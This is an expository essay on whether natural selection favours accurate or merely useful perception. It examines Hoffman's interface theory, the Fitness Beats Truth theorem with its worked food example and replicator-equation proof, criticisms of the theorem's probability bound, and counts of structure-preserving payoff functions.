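# Fitness versus truth: does natural selection favour accurate perception or merely useful perception?

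## The question and its terms

Perception is the process by which an organism's surroundings affect its internal state through its senses. Philosophers have long asked whether those internal states show the world as it is. Evolutionary theory makes the question more specific: does natural selection favour perception that represents the world accurately, or only perception that helps an organism survive and reproduce, whether or not it is accurate? Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, has argued with several co-authors since about 2009 that selection favours useful perception, and that accurate perception generally dies out where it differs from useful perception. Most vision scientists have assumed that selection favours accuracy.

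### The usual view and Hoffman's denial

The usual view is that natural selection favours accurate perception, because ancestors who perceived their surroundings more accurately left more offspring, who inherited the better senses. On this view, after thousands of generations, people can trust what they see in normal conditions. David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) shaped the modern study of sight, wrote that people "compute explicit properties of the real visible surfaces out there", and thought that visual systems had evolved gradually towards more objective descriptions. Stephen Palmer wrote in his textbook *Vision Science* (1999) that vision is useful "precisely because it is so accurate". Zygmunt Pizlo and colleagues (2014) made the strongest claim, that perception without veridicality (the field's word for accuracy about the world) "would be like physics without the conservation laws".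 Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017) quote all three as proponents of the view they dispute in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*.

Marr did not credit every animal with accurate perception. He thought that a frog detects small, moving, black spots of about the right size, not flies, and that a housefly relies on a few parameters to steer its flight. In the 2015 paper *The interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash take up this point and ask what justifies the belief that selection gave humans something of a different kind if it gave flies and frogs useful shortcuts.

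Others had doubts before them. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) cites the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who held that a nervous system's main job is to get the body's parts where they should be, and that truth "takes the hindmost". It contrasts her view with that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who saw nothing in evolutionary biology to suggest that cognition is for anything other than forming true beliefs. Hoffman at first agreed with Fodor. In a short piece for Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists, he recalls believing that wrong perceptions lead to wrong actions and so to fewer offspring. He changed his mind because reproduction depends on fitness and not on truth, and because accurate perception takes time and energy that a shortcut would save.

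Hoffman instead proposes the interface theory, which holds that perception guides action without resembling the world. The fullest informal account is his handbook chapter *The Interface Theory of Perception*, which has the same title as the 2015 paper. A text file's icon may be green, rectangular and in the middle of a computer's screen, but the file itself has none of these properties. The icon lets the user edit or delete the file by hiding the transistors, voltages and software underneath. Hoffman claims that space and time as people perceive them are the desktop, and that physical objects are the icons.

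An obvious objection to Donald Hoffman's view is that if a rattlesnake is only an icon, like those on a computer desktop, he should be willing to pick one up. He replies that he wouldn't carelessly drag a file's icon to the bin either. One can take an icon seriously, because acting on it has consequences, without taking it literally.

A computer desktop misrepresents some relations and gets others right. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) point out in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that two files shown in one folder may be stored in quite different places on the disk, but a folder shown inside another folder really is inside it in the computer's filing system. Whether the desktop counts as "accurate" therefore depends on which relations one has in mind, and much of the dispute about perception depends on the same question.

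### World states, percepts and payoffs

The models on both sides share three parts, which are world states, percepts and an encoding. Suppose the quantity of water in a territory ranges from 0 to 100. Each quantity is a world state, meaning one of the ways the world can be in the model. The organism has four percepts, the internal states that sensing can put it in, with the arbitrary labels red, yellow, green and blue. An encoding, also called a perceptual map in the papers, is the rule that assigns a percept to each world state. One possible encoding, called the ordered encoding here, divides the range into four equal bands, with red for 0 to 25, yellow for 25 to 50, green for 50 to 75 and blue for 75 to 100.

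A fitness function, or payoff function, gives the reproductive payoff of a world state for a particular organism, in a particular bodily condition, taking a particular kind of action. In the 2020 paper, Prakash and colleagues use the example of eucalyptus leaves, which feed a hungry koala, poison a hungry person and do nothing for a koala that has eaten and wants to mate. Once a modeller fixes the organism, condition and action, the function assigns a non-negative number to every world state.

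That rule may be monotonic, meaning that payoff only rises, or only falls, as the quantity increases. The rule for water is not monotonic, since payoff peaks somewhere in the middle. An animal dies of thirst with too little water and drowns with too much. Prakash and colleagues give salt and oxygen as further examples and expect such peaks to be common, because organisms have to keep many internal conditions within narrow limits.

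As an invented example, let payoff be 100 at a quantity of 50 and fall in a straight line to 0 at either end, with all quantities equally common. Under the ordered encoding, the average payoff is 25 for red, 75 for yellow, 75 for green and 25 for blue. Yellow and green represent different quantities of water but have the same average payoff, so telling them apart doesn't help the organism predict its payoff. A payoff-tuned encoding instead uses blue for quantities within 12.5 of the peak, green for the next strip on each side, yellow for the strips beyond those and red for the two extremes. The average payoffs are then 87.5 for blue, 62.5 for green, 37.5 for yellow and 12.5 for red, so all four percepts are worth telling apart.

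An organism that picks one of two territories blindly would earn 50 on average. With the ordered encoding it earns 62.5, with the payoff-tuned encoding 65.6, and with perfect knowledge of both quantities it would earn 66.7. The advantage of tuning is small here, though large enough for selection to act on over many generations. However, an organism that senses red under the payoff-tuned encoding cannot tell a nearly dry territory from a flooded one. Its best estimate of the quantity, by simple averaging, is 50, a quantity that never produces red.

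A percept is usually consistent with several world states, as red is here. The posterior is the set of probabilities of those states given the percept. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a state is proportional to how likely the state was beforehand, multiplied by how likely it is to produce the percept. In vision research, the percept is typically an image on the retina, and the states are three-dimensional scenes that could have produced it. Many scenes fit any one image, so the visual system relies on prior assumptions, for example that light comes from above.

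A perceiver can use a posterior to find the most probable state or to calculate the expected payoff. Suppose that, given a percept, the quantity is 50 with probability 0.4, 5 with probability 0.3 and 95 with probability 0.3. The most probable state is 50, and its payoff on the curve above is 100. The expected payoff, which weights each state's payoff by its probability, is 0.4 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 46. A perceiver that acts on the most probable state will treat this territory as the best possible, although on average it is slightly worse than a territory picked blindly. The Fitness Beats Truth theorem, Hoffman and his co-authors' main formal result, concerns this difference between acting on the most probable state and acting on the expected payoff.

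Prakash and colleagues treat choosing the most probable state as the truth-seeking strategy because it gives the best chance of being exactly right. Another candidate is the average of the posterior, which Bayesian models of vision often use when large errors matter more than small ones.

### What "veridical" can mean

Cohen (2015), in *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception*, objects that the case against accurate perception rests on misunderstandings early in the argument. Whether or not that is right, "accurate" has several meanings, and a perceiver can be accurate in one sense but not in another. None of these meanings requires perception to be complete. Human eyes respond to only a narrow band of the electromagnetic spectrum, for example, and nobody in the debate counts that as inaccuracy.

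In one sense, perception is accurate if different world states always produce different percepts. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, calls this full veridicality. It requires at least as many percepts as world states, so 101 if the water comes in whole units from 0 to 100. His weaker standard, ecological veridicality, requires different percepts only where some task the organism faces depends on the difference. If the organism's only task had the payoff curve above, quantities of 20 and 80 could share a percept because they have the same payoff, and 51 percepts would be enough.

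Preserving order is different from preserving distinctions. Sounds with larger pressure waves seem louder, so hearing preserves the order of the physical quantity within its working range. The ordered encoding of water also preserves order, even though it lumps 25 units' worth of quantities into each percept. A perceiver with 101 percepts assigned at random would keep every distinction but lose the order. Many people mean something close to preserving order when they call perception accurate. The Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* commentary describes the common assumption that if A looks farther away than B, that is because it is farther away. Edelman (2014) generalises this idea in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*. He accepts that percepts need not resemble objects, but argues that they can still be truthful about relations and that selection should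 favour this kind of truth.

A stricter requirement is that the encoding preserve all the structure of the world, or of the part of it that the organism senses. Such an encoding is called a homomorphism, a mapping that carries relations among the things mapped over to corresponding relations among their images. These relations include order, distance, proportion and the ways an object can rotate. Hearing, for example, preserves the order of sound amplitudes but not their proportions. For a tone of 3,000 hertz, Prakash and colleagues give perceived loudness as proportional to the amplitude raised to the power 0.67, so doubling the amplitude multiplies the loudness by about 1.6. They still count this map as faithful because order is the structure they are checking.

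Hoffman's boldest claim is that space, time and physical objects are the wrong vocabulary for describing reality, so no correction to our estimates could make them true. A perceiver has the right vocabulary if the terms in which it perceives, such as shape, position and duration, apply to the world at all. It can still make mistakes within that vocabulary. For example, a visual system that assumes light comes from above will misread a surface lit from below, even though it describes the surface in suitable terms. Perception in the wrong vocabulary can also correspond usefully to the world, as when a weather map prints hot regions in red and preserves the order of temperatures, although temperatures have no colour. Hoffman's claim therefore needs a separate argument, because it goes far beyond showing that some encoding fails to preserve order.

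### The 2015 classification

Hoffman and colleagues call encodings perceptual strategies and classify them by whether the percepts are themselves part of the world and by how much of the world's structure the encoding preserves.

| Strategy | Are percepts part of the world? | What the encoding preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient realist | Percepts and world states are the same set | All structure, one to one |
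| Naïve realist | Yes, they make up a portion of it | All structure of that portion, one to one |
| Critical realist | Not necessarily | All structure, though states may merge |
| Hybrid realist | Some are (shape, motion), others are not (colour, taste) | As for the critical realist, and one to one for the percepts that are part of the world |
| Interface | Not necessarily | Nothing beyond a systematic link between the probabilities of percepts and of events in the world |

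Nobody seriously defends omniscient realism for human beings, who see only the front surfaces of opaque things; it is included for completeness. Critical realism allows for cases such as two lights with different spectra that look the same colour. Its hybrid form has a long history. Galileo thought that tastes, odours and colours would disappear if the creatures that sense them did, and John Locke made a related distinction between primary and secondary qualities. Hoffman and colleagues find that many scientists and philosophers hold the hybrid view today. The draft of the 2015 paper uses different names: its "naïve realist" is the published omniscient realist, its "strong" critical realist is the published naïve realist, and its "weak" critical realist is the published critical realist.

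Naïve and hybrid realists are both special cases of the critical realist, and every encoding on the list is an interface strategy, because that class imposes almost no conditions. Hoffman defends the strict interface strategy, meaning an interface strategy that is not also critical realist. Whether an encoding counts as strict depends on how much structure the modeller has put into the world. In the water example, order is the only structure, so the ordered encoding is critical realist and the payoff-tuned encoding is strict interface. If encodings must also preserve proportion, the ordered encoding becomes strict interface too, even though what the organism senses has not changed.

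### Four kinds of evidence

A proof shows what follows from its assumptions in every case they cover, including cases nobody would think to try, but it cannot show that any animal meets those assumptions. The conclusions here depend heavily on assumptions about whether there is one payoff function or many and whether the encoding can change.

In simulations of the kind that Berke and colleagues describe, artificial foragers with different perceptual encodings compete. A program gives each forager a random encoding, scores its choices and breeds the next generation from the better scorers, with occasional mutations, often for hundreds or thousands of generations. Such a simulation can produce encodings that were absent at the start, and it can show whether selection reaches an encoding that has been proved best. It shows this only for the environments that the programmer built.

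Studies of animals and people examine encodings that selection has actually produced. An experimenter can test whether perception keeps distinctions or order by comparing what an observer perceives with what an instrument records. Whether such a comparison could ever test vocabulary is disputed, because Prakash and colleagues argue that people build and read the instruments using the same perceptual terms that are in question.

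A trained neural network is a program whose internal settings have been adjusted automatically until it performs well. Researchers can study such a network more fully than an animal, because they can specify its world completely, vary its tasks one at a time and record every internal state. Dalla Riva asks whether accuracy is favoured by natural selection and by network training, since both reward performance rather than truth as such. How much we can learn about animals from networks depends on how similar the two processes are. Training adjusts one network by small corrections, whereas selection works on a population whose members breed and die.

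## The Fitness Beats Truth theorem

Chetan Prakash, Kyle Stephens, Donald Hoffman, Manish Singh and Chris Fields released the Fitness Beats Truth theorem as a preprint in 2017 and published it in *Acta Biotheoretica* in 2021. The theorem compares two imaginary kinds of organism that receive the same percepts and know the same facts about their surroundings. One uses the Truth strategy and acts on the most probable state of the world, while the other uses the Fitness-only strategy and acts on the expected payoff. In the preprint, Prakash and colleagues conclude that Fitness-only will usually drive Truth to extinction, and that trying to estimate the true state of the world "confers no evolutionary benefit whatsoever".

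### The game and the two strategies

Two organisms compete for territories that each hold some quantity of a resource such as food. One organism picks a territory and receives its payoff, and then the other picks from those that remain. Neither can observe the quantities directly, so they must choose based on the percept each territory produces. Hoffman's group had simulated such contests on computers before the theorem existed.

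Both organisms know the payoff function for their present condition and action, the prior probabilities of the world states, and the encoding. The encoding may be noisy, so the same world state can produce different percepts.

A Truth player first estimates which world state most probably caused each percept on offer. This is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The player then chooses the percept whose estimated state has the highest payoff.

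A Fitness-only player uses the whole posterior, rather than a single state, to calculate the expected payoff F(x) of each percept x. It then chooses the percept with the highest F(x).

The Truth player consults the payoff function before choosing, but it is at a disadvantage because it has already discarded everything in the posterior except the most probable state.

The two players also have the same encoding. Prakash and colleagues write each strategy as a shared sensory map followed by a ranking of the percepts, and only the rankings differ, so the game cannot compare the ordered and payoff-tuned encodings of water described earlier. The theorem is about how an organism should use its percepts. The 2017 proof does not compare encodings, although Dalla Riva summarises the theorem as showing that encodings tuned to fitness generally beat encodings that represent the world faithfully.

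### The food example

Prakash and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three foods and two percepts, x1 and x2. The letters for the foods are added here for convenience.

| Food | Prior probability | Chance of producing x1 | Chance of producing x2 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Food A is rare and very nourishing, and the other two foods are common and mediocre. An organism has to choose between one item that produces x1 and one that produces x2.

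The overall probability of x1 is the sum, over the three foods, of the prior multiplied by the chance of producing x1. That is 1/28 + 9/28 + 3/28 = 13/28. The same sum for x2 is 3/28 + 3/28 + 9/28 = 15/28. Dividing each term by its total gives the posteriors:

- Given x1, the food is A with probability 1/13, B with probability 9/13 and C with probability 3/13.
- Given x2, the food is A with probability 1/5, B with probability 1/5 and C with probability 3/5.

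The most probable cause of x1 is therefore food B, and the most probable cause of x2 is food C. A Truth player compares B's payoff of 4 with C's payoff of 3 and chooses x1.

A Fitness-only player compares the expected payoffs:

- F(x1) = (1/13 × 20) + (9/13 × 4) + (3/13 × 3) = 65/13 = 5
- F(x2) = (1/5 × 20) + (1/5 × 4) + (3/5 × 3) = 6.6

The Fitness player chooses x2 and earns 6.6 on average, against 5 for the Truth player. An organism that ignored its senses and chose by coin toss would average 5.8, which is also more than the Truth player earns.

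The Truth player chooses wrongly because food A is never the most probable cause of x1 or x2. The player therefore ignores A's payoff of 20, although x2 signals food A one time in five and x1 only one time in thirteen. Prakash and colleagues don't discuss how large A's payoff must be for this to matter, but the answer follows from their numbers. If A's payoff is v, then F(x1) = (v + 45)/13 and F(x2) = (v + 13)/5, and these are equal when v is 7. Below 7 both players choose x1, so the example depends on a rare state being worth far more than the common ones.

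### The proof

The proof reduces the game to four average payoffs. A Fitness-only player earns *a* against another Fitness-only player and *b* against a Truth player. A Truth player earns *c* against a Fitness-only player and *d* against another Truth player.

Prakash and colleagues then use the replicator equation, a standard model of selection in a very large population, in which a type's share grows when it earns more than the average. Suppose a fraction *p* of the population is Fitness-only and opponents meet at random. A Fitness-only player earns *ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) on average and a Truth player earns *cp* + *d*(1 − *p*). The difference between them is

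*p*(*a* − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(*b* − *d*).

If *a* is at least as large as *c* and *b* is at least as large as *d*, with at least one strictly larger, this difference is positive for any mixture of the two types. Fitness-only then grows from any starting share until Truth is extinct. This is what dominance means in the theorem. With other payoffs, the two types can coexist, or the winner can depend on which type was more common at the start.

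The preprint does not apply these formulas to the food example, but doing so is easy. When two players of the same type meet, each has an even chance of going first, and the second player takes the remaining item, so *a* and *d* are both (6.6 + 5)/2 = 5.8. When the types differ, each gets the item it wants, so *b* is 6.6 and *c* is 5. Fitness-only is ahead by 0.8 in every mixture, but only because it leaves Truth the worse item when the two types meet. A population made up entirely of Truth players would eat exactly as well as one made up entirely of Fitness-only players, because in either case the two competitors take both items.

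For the general case, let F1 and F2 be the expected payoffs of the percepts that Fitness-only ranks first and second, and T1 and T2 those of the percepts that Truth ranks first and second. T1 cannot exceed F1 because Fitness-only, by definition, ranks a percept with the highest expected payoff first. The rest of the argument depends on whether the two strategies rank the same percept first.

| Payoff | If the favourites differ | If the favourites coincide |
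|---|---|---|
| *a*: Fitness-only against Fitness-only | (F1 + F2)/2 | (F1 + F2)/2 |
| *b*: Fitness-only against Truth | F1 | F2 in the preprint |
| *c*: Truth against Fitness-only | T1 | (T1 + T2)/2 |
| *d*: Truth against Truth | (T1 + T2)/2 | (T1 + T2)/2 |

Suppose the favourites differ and there are no exact ties. Truth's favourite is at best the second most valuable percept, so T1 is at most F2, and *c* is less than *a*. T1 and T2 belong to different percepts, which cannot both be worth F1, so *d* is less than *b*. Fitness-only therefore strictly dominates.

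The preprint contains a slip in the case where the two strategies have the same favourite. Prakash and colleagues assume that each player has an even chance of going first, and they apply that rule to *c*. For *b*, however, they give Fitness-only its second choice every time. Two strategies that ranked every percept identically would then earn different amounts, which can't be right. With the even-chance rule applied to both, *b* is (F1 + F2)/2, which can't be lower than *d*. The correction helps the theorem, because Fitness-only then never does worse than Truth, whether or not they share a favourite, and it still wins outright if they agree on the first choice and differ on the second.

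Prakash and colleagues extend the result to finite populations, in which luck also matters. In a population of N individuals, a single mutant with no advantage takes over with probability 1/N. When the favourites differ, a Fitness-only mutant's chance is higher than 1/N at any population size, unless selection is weak, meaning that the game's payoffs only slightly affect reproduction. In that case, the population must also be large enough. They acknowledge in a footnote to the preprint that the size required depends on the payoffs and has no upper limit.

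### How often the two strategies disagree

The 2017 preprint also gives a lower bound on the probability, over all possible fitness functions and priors, that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth. The bound is (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of percepts. It is 1/3 for 4 percepts, 7/9 (about 78%) for 10, and 97/99 (about 98%) for 100, and it exceeds one half when there are more than five percepts. Prakash and colleagues infer that richer perceptual systems face stronger selection against Truth.

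The two strategies can have the same favourite percept in n ways, one for each percept. Prakash and colleagues divide n by n(n − 1)/2, the number of pairs of different percepts, and get 2/(n − 1) as the probability that the strategies share a favourite. Subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

But n(n − 1)/2 counts only pairs of *different* percepts, which include none of the n coincidences, so the division does not give a probability. With two percepts, the formula makes the probability of a coincidence 2. With three, it makes a coincidence certain, although two strategies can disagree about three percepts.

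The count is easy to correct if the two strategies' favourites are independent of each other. Each strategy can favour any of n percepts, which gives n × n combinations, and in n of these both favour the same percept. The strategies then disagree with probability (n − 1)/n, which is 75% for 4 percepts, 90% for 10 and 99% for 100. These are all higher than the preprint's figures, so on this assumption its bound is true but lower than it needs to be.

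However, the favourites are not independent in general, because both players use the same posterior and the same payoff function, and the most probable state contributes to the expected payoff as well as to the Truth player's estimate. In the extreme case, only one state can cause each percept. The posterior then puts all its weight on that state, so the expected payoff is that state's payoff and the two strategies rank every percept identically. Fitness-only then never strictly dominates, even with a thousand percepts, although the bound would put the probability of strict dominance above 99%.

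Prakash and colleagues allow for a continuous range of world states and only a finite number of percepts, and in that setting percepts have many causes. But they also say it is enough to think of the world as a finite set, and their bound includes the number of percepts but not the number of world states. The bound needs a condition on how many states share each percept.

To see roughly how much this matters, suppose every percept has m possible causes, nearly equally probable, with one slightly ahead. Payoffs are random, except that one randomly chosen state is worth vastly more than all the others, much as food A was. Fitness-only always favours the percept that this outstanding state produces. With probability 1/m, the outstanding state is also the most probable cause of its percept, and then Truth favours the same percept. Otherwise, Truth favours that percept only by chance, with probability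 1/n. The two strategies therefore favour different percepts with probability (1 − 1/m)(1 − 1/n).

| Number of percepts | 2017 bound | Independent favourites | Outstanding state, 2 causes per percept | Outstanding state, 10 causes per percept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.3% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 77.8% | 90.0% | 45.0% | 81.0% |
| 100 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 49.5% | 89.1% |

These rates measure how often the first choices differ, which is what the preprint's count was meant to estimate. Fitness-only can still gain something from a better second choice when the first choices agree. Even so, with two causes per percept, increasing the number of percepts from 10 to 100 hardly changes how often the first choices differ, while increasing the causes per percept from two to ten changes it a great deal.

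The answer also depends on which payoff functions count as typical. Prakash and colleagues treat the payoff function and the prior as unrelated and allow payoffs to vary arbitrarily from one world state to the next. They defend a similar choice in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, where they prove a different theorem by counting every payoff function equally. They argue there that equal counting is the standard unbiased choice and that anyone who prefers another weighting has to explain why natural selection would dictate it, which they believe nobody can do.

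Physiology seems to explain at least part of this. An animal with 50 units of water is in nearly the same condition as one with 49, so neighbouring quantities should have similar payoffs. Functions that vary this gradually are a tiny minority of all possible functions, but they may be a large majority of the ones that organisms face. In the earlier water example, payoff peaks at 50 units and an ordered encoding divides the range into four bands. If quantities near 50 are slightly more common than the rest, a Truth player estimates 50 for both middle bands, 25 for the lowest and 75 for the highest. It therefore prefers the middle bands, as does a Fitness-only player.

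Where the two strategies disagree under gradual payoffs, the Truth player loses less from each disagreement as percepts get finer. Payoff in the water example changes by 2 for each unit of water. With n equal bands, payoffs within one band differ by at most 200/n, so the Truth player misjudges the value of any percept by at most that much and loses at most 400/n by choosing wrongly. With 100 percepts, the loss is no more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 100, whatever the prior. Under the replicator equation, any advantage, however small, eventually drives the other strategy extinct, but in a real, finite population, chance can outweigh a small enough advantage. More percepts may therefore make disagreement more frequent while weakening selection, which is not what one would expect from the preprint's claim about richer perceptual systems.

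In the abstract of the 2021 version, Prakash and colleagues still say the theorem quantifies how far Fitness-only dominates and how its dominance grows with the number of percepts. The abstract contains no formula, so the criticism of the count applies to the 2017 proof. That criticism does not affect the inequality between F1 and T1.

### A perceiver that keeps the whole posterior

Suppose a third organism enters the food game. To learn what is really out there, it works out the probability of every food given its percept and keeps all of these probabilities. It then uses them to choose the item worth most on average. The averages are 5 for x1 and 6.6 for x2, so it chooses x2 and earns exactly what the Fitness-only player earns. Prakash and colleagues don't include such an organism in the preprint. If they did, it would tie with Fitness-only, because both use the same calculation to choose.

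The contest is therefore between a strategy that uses a single best guess and one that uses the full posterior. The second strategy wins, and in one sense it is better informed, because a perceiver who knows that x2 means food A one time in five knows more about the world than one who has concluded that x2 means food C.

Having the correct probabilities also helps. Suppose a Fitness-only player believed, wrongly, that food A produces x1 three times in four. It would value x1 at 7 and x2 at about 4.5, choose x1 and get 5, the same as the Truth player. The winning strategy needs either correct probabilities or something that has the same effect, so it is hard to accept that tracking the state of the world brings no benefit at all.

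That last qualification matters because an organism could play Fitness-only in a simpler way. It could carry just two numbers, 5 for x1 and 6.6 for x2, which selection had fixed by trial and error over many generations. It would play perfectly with no information about foods. This is much closer to what Hoffman means by an interface. The theorem gives no reason to expect this organism rather than the one with the posterior, because both earn 6.6. Selection might favour the two numbers if they required less energy, but Prakash and colleagues expressly leave energy use out of the example.

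The Truth strategy is partly what Bayesian vision scientists defend. Many of them describe the goal of vision as finding the scene that most probably produced the image, and Prakash and colleagues cite several. The MAP estimate is the right choice if every error is equally bad, but, as noted earlier, Bayesian models often use the average of the posterior instead.

Using the average instead would not generally solve the Truth player's problem. In the earlier example of a single uncertain territory, the average quantity was also the most probable one, so a perceiver acting on it would overrate the territory just as much. The average is safe only if payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the quantity. Any single estimate can mislead when the payoff function bends, so the theorem counts against acting on one estimate as if it were certain.

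Under Bayesian decision theory, the general theory of choice under uncertainty on which these vision models draw, a chooser should weigh the consequences of each action by the whole posterior, as Fitness-only does, rather than acting as if the most probable scene were certain. A vision scientist can hold that people *see* the most probable scene without holding that they *act* as if no other scene were possible. The organism's loss depends on how much information the visual system passes on to whatever chooses the action. If it passes on only one interpretation, the organism incurs the fitness loss that the theorem describes, but the organism can avoid much of that loss if the visual system also passes on some measure of uncertainty.

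Prakash and colleagues discuss a related worry that averaging over many possible worlds seems implausible when we experience only one. They reply that this fact about experience does not support the idea that perception estimates the true state. In their own theory, perception does involve probabilistic inference, but the inference selects among percepts, which need not resemble anything in the world. They say they put both strategies in the standard Bayesian framework only so that the two could compete on equal terms. In the abstract of the 2021 version, they reason similarly that if perception involves inference to states of the objective world, then a strategy that does not try to estimate the true state does better.

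This makes the theorem an argument against the framework on the framework's own terms. The argument has a problem, because the framework's standard advice is to maximise expected payoff, and an organism that does so using the full posterior ties with Fitness-only. The theorem also does not test whether terms such as shape and distance apply to reality, since both players calculate with the same set of world states. Prakash and colleagues may be right that identifying those states with reality is a mistake, but they need other grounds for saying so.

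### Changing payoffs and complex actions

Prakash and colleagues also anticipate the objection that real payoffs change, sometimes quickly. They answer that both players face the same payoff function at any moment, so the comparison between them has the same result as before.

The answer is correct for the strategy as they define it, because a Fitness-only player always knows the current payoff function and can recalculate, but not for an organism that carries two fixed numbers. Suppose the animal has just eaten food A and another helping is worth nothing. The expected payoffs become about 3.5 for x1 and 2.6 for x2, so the preference should reverse. An animal that keeps the posterior can combine it with the new payoffs and switch to x1, while one with the old numbers keeps choosing x2 until learning or selection replaces them. If its needs change in a few regular ways, it can carry a pair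 of numbers for each, so whether fixed numbers are enough depends on how many such needs there are. Dalla Riva treats the theorem as the special case of a single task and proves separate results for many tasks that share one encoding.

Feldman (2020), writing about the evolution of the mind in *On the Evolution of Subjective Experience*, argues that nature determines how fit an action is, but the organism can only estimate that fitness with an internal model. For an amoeba or a human reflex, the estimate amounts to starting the right action at once, while more complex creatures may need to explore and plan. Prakash and colleagues assume that the payoff function is known, so they leave out the problem of estimating it.

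Robert Worden, a theoretical neurobiologist at University College London, criticises the theorem in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024), which is mainly about how bees and bats could work out the positions of objects from their own movement. He notes that each animal in the theorem makes only one simple choice, which territory to go to. He says that "fitness does not need truth" for simple choices, because they have low information content and a shortcut from percept to action can handle them without a model of the world.

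Controlling a limb is different because an animal that reaches for food, grasps it or dodges a moving object has to produce long sequences of graded muscular forces, all of which depend on the same facts about where things are. Worden argues that no shortcut can cover so many actions, and that the animal needs an internal model that preserves the geometry of real space, so that straight lines remain nearly straight. Selection acts on this model at every waking moment, and he estimates that it may account for more than 95% of the steady selection pressure on brains. The estimate is a guess, but his basic argument does not depend on it.

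Suppose an animal can distinguish 1,000 positions of a fruit and move its arm in 1,000 ways. A table of the expected payoffs for grasping the fruit would need a million entries, one for each combination, and pushing the fruit away would require another million. A model of where the fruit is, together with a general rule for how movements change the arm's position, can serve both purposes and many more.

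An organism that maximises expected payoff does at least as well as one that acts on a single estimate, however many actions it can choose from. Worden's conclusion that Fitness Beats Truth holds only where the choice of action is simple is therefore too strong as a statement about the mathematics. He agrees that the fittest animal acts as if it had maximised expected payoff, and he calls his own equation for the best possible cognition a fitness-first rule. His criticism is better read as a claim about what an animal needs in its head to act this way. An animal with few choices can play Fitness-only with a few stored numbers, but one with many choices that depend on the same facts may have to represent those facts.

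Worden has a harder time showing that the representation must have the geometry of real space. A consistently distorted map could guide an arm equally well if the rules for movement made up for the distortion, so selection would favour the undistorted map only if it were simpler or took fewer resources. He reports that all known neural encodings of space are highly distorted, in ways that vary between species, and that neurons seem too slow and imprecise to store positions as accurately as his theory requires. He proposes that the brain stores them in a wave instead, perhaps in the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the mammalian brain. His evidence for the wave is indirect and mostly anatomical, and he presents the wave as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Without it, his argument still supports a model that keeps the distinctions an animal's movements depend on, but this is a weaker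 kind of accuracy than he claims.

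## Whether payoffs preserve the structure of the world

The two players in the Fitness Beats Truth theorem share one encoding, so the theorem cannot show which encodings selection produces. Prakash and colleagues address that question in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*. They argue that selection acts on perception only through payoffs, so perception can evolve to reflect a structure in the world only if the payoffs preserve it. They count the possible payoff functions, find that very few preserve any of four common structures, and conclude that the probability of perceiving each structure accurately is zero.

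### From payoffs to percepts

The diagram of a railway line above a carriage door is an everyday example of a homomorphism, the structure-preserving map described earlier. It preserves the order of the stations along the track, but it doesn't preserve the distances between them if the designer has spaced them evenly.

Prakash and colleagues ask whether payoff functions preserve structure in this way. They imagine a creature, the kritre, that eats a substance called stuph and sees only light grey and dark grey. An "ordered" kritre (the label is added here) sees light grey where there is a lot of stuph and dark grey elsewhere. A "banded" kritre sees light grey where there is a medium amount and dark grey where there is either little or a lot. If more stuph is always better, payoff preserves the order of amounts, and the ordered kritre's accurate perception is fitter because it can feed wherever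 it sees light grey. If payoff peaks at a medium amount, the banded kritre is fitter, because each of the ordered kritre's colours covers both good and poor sites. In their oxygen example, the peak is narrow, because people can live only in air with 19.5% to 23.5% oxygen.

Their theorems are about payoff functions and involve no assumptions about senses or brains. A conclusion about perception also requires the premise that selection tunes percepts closely to payoffs. Yet they say in the same paper that a trait only has to beat the competition to be selected, and that perception is not an accurate record of payoffs either. If percepts follow payoffs only loosely, they can preserve an order in the world that the payoffs do not.

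Temperature seems to be such a case. People feel it as a range from cold to hot, although both extremes kill. Prakash and colleagues themselves list warmth, along with brightness, heaviness and electric shock, among the sensations that fit Stevens' power law, under which a physically stronger stimulus feels stronger. They doubt that we can use physical instruments to check whether perception is accurate. But even if we can learn nothing about ultimate reality from a thermometer, payoff peaks in the middle of its scale and felt warmth does not, so felt warmth is not simply tuned to payoff.

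### Counting payoffs that preserve order

Suppose there are n world states and m payoff levels. Each state can have any of the m levels, so there are mⁿ possible payoff functions. With four states and four levels, that is 256.

The functions that never decrease as the quantity rises correspond one-to-one with the ways to insert three dividers into the ordered list of four states, where each divider marks a move up to the next payoff level. For example, 1 | 2 3 | | 4 gives state 1 the lowest level, states 2 and 3 the second, and state 4 the highest, with no state at the third. The four states and three dividers fill seven places, and there are 35 ways to choose three of those places for the dividers, so 35 of the 256 functions, or 13.7%, never decrease. With 10 states and 10 levels, the same method gives 92,378 functions out of 10 billion, or about 0.0009%.

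Prakash and colleagues count slightly differently. They include functions that never increase, and they leave out functions that never reach the top payoff level because they accept that some of these are implausible. They call the rest admissible. For four states and four payoff levels, their formula gives 40 of 175 functions, or 23%, although the 40 includes the function that gives every state the top payoff twice. For 10 states and 10 levels, it gives 97,240 out of about 6.5 billion. They prove that the share goes to zero as the number of states grows, whether the number of payoff levels stays fixed or grows at the same rate. The share shrinks because each extra state can have any payoff in an arbitrary function but only a few possible payoffs in an order-preserving one.

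This count is generous in that it includes functions that give every state the same payoff and so carry no information about the states' order. If payoff had to rise strictly from each state to the next, only one of the 256 functions would pass.

### Symmetry, rotation and probability

Prakash and colleagues prove similar theorems for three other structures. The last column of this table gives the results of their formulas for 10 states and 10 payoff levels, as a share of admissible functions.

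| Structure | What it describes | Functions that preserve it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total order | Magnitudes, such as loudness | 2 × the number of ways to choose m − 1 things from n + m − 2 | 0.0015% |
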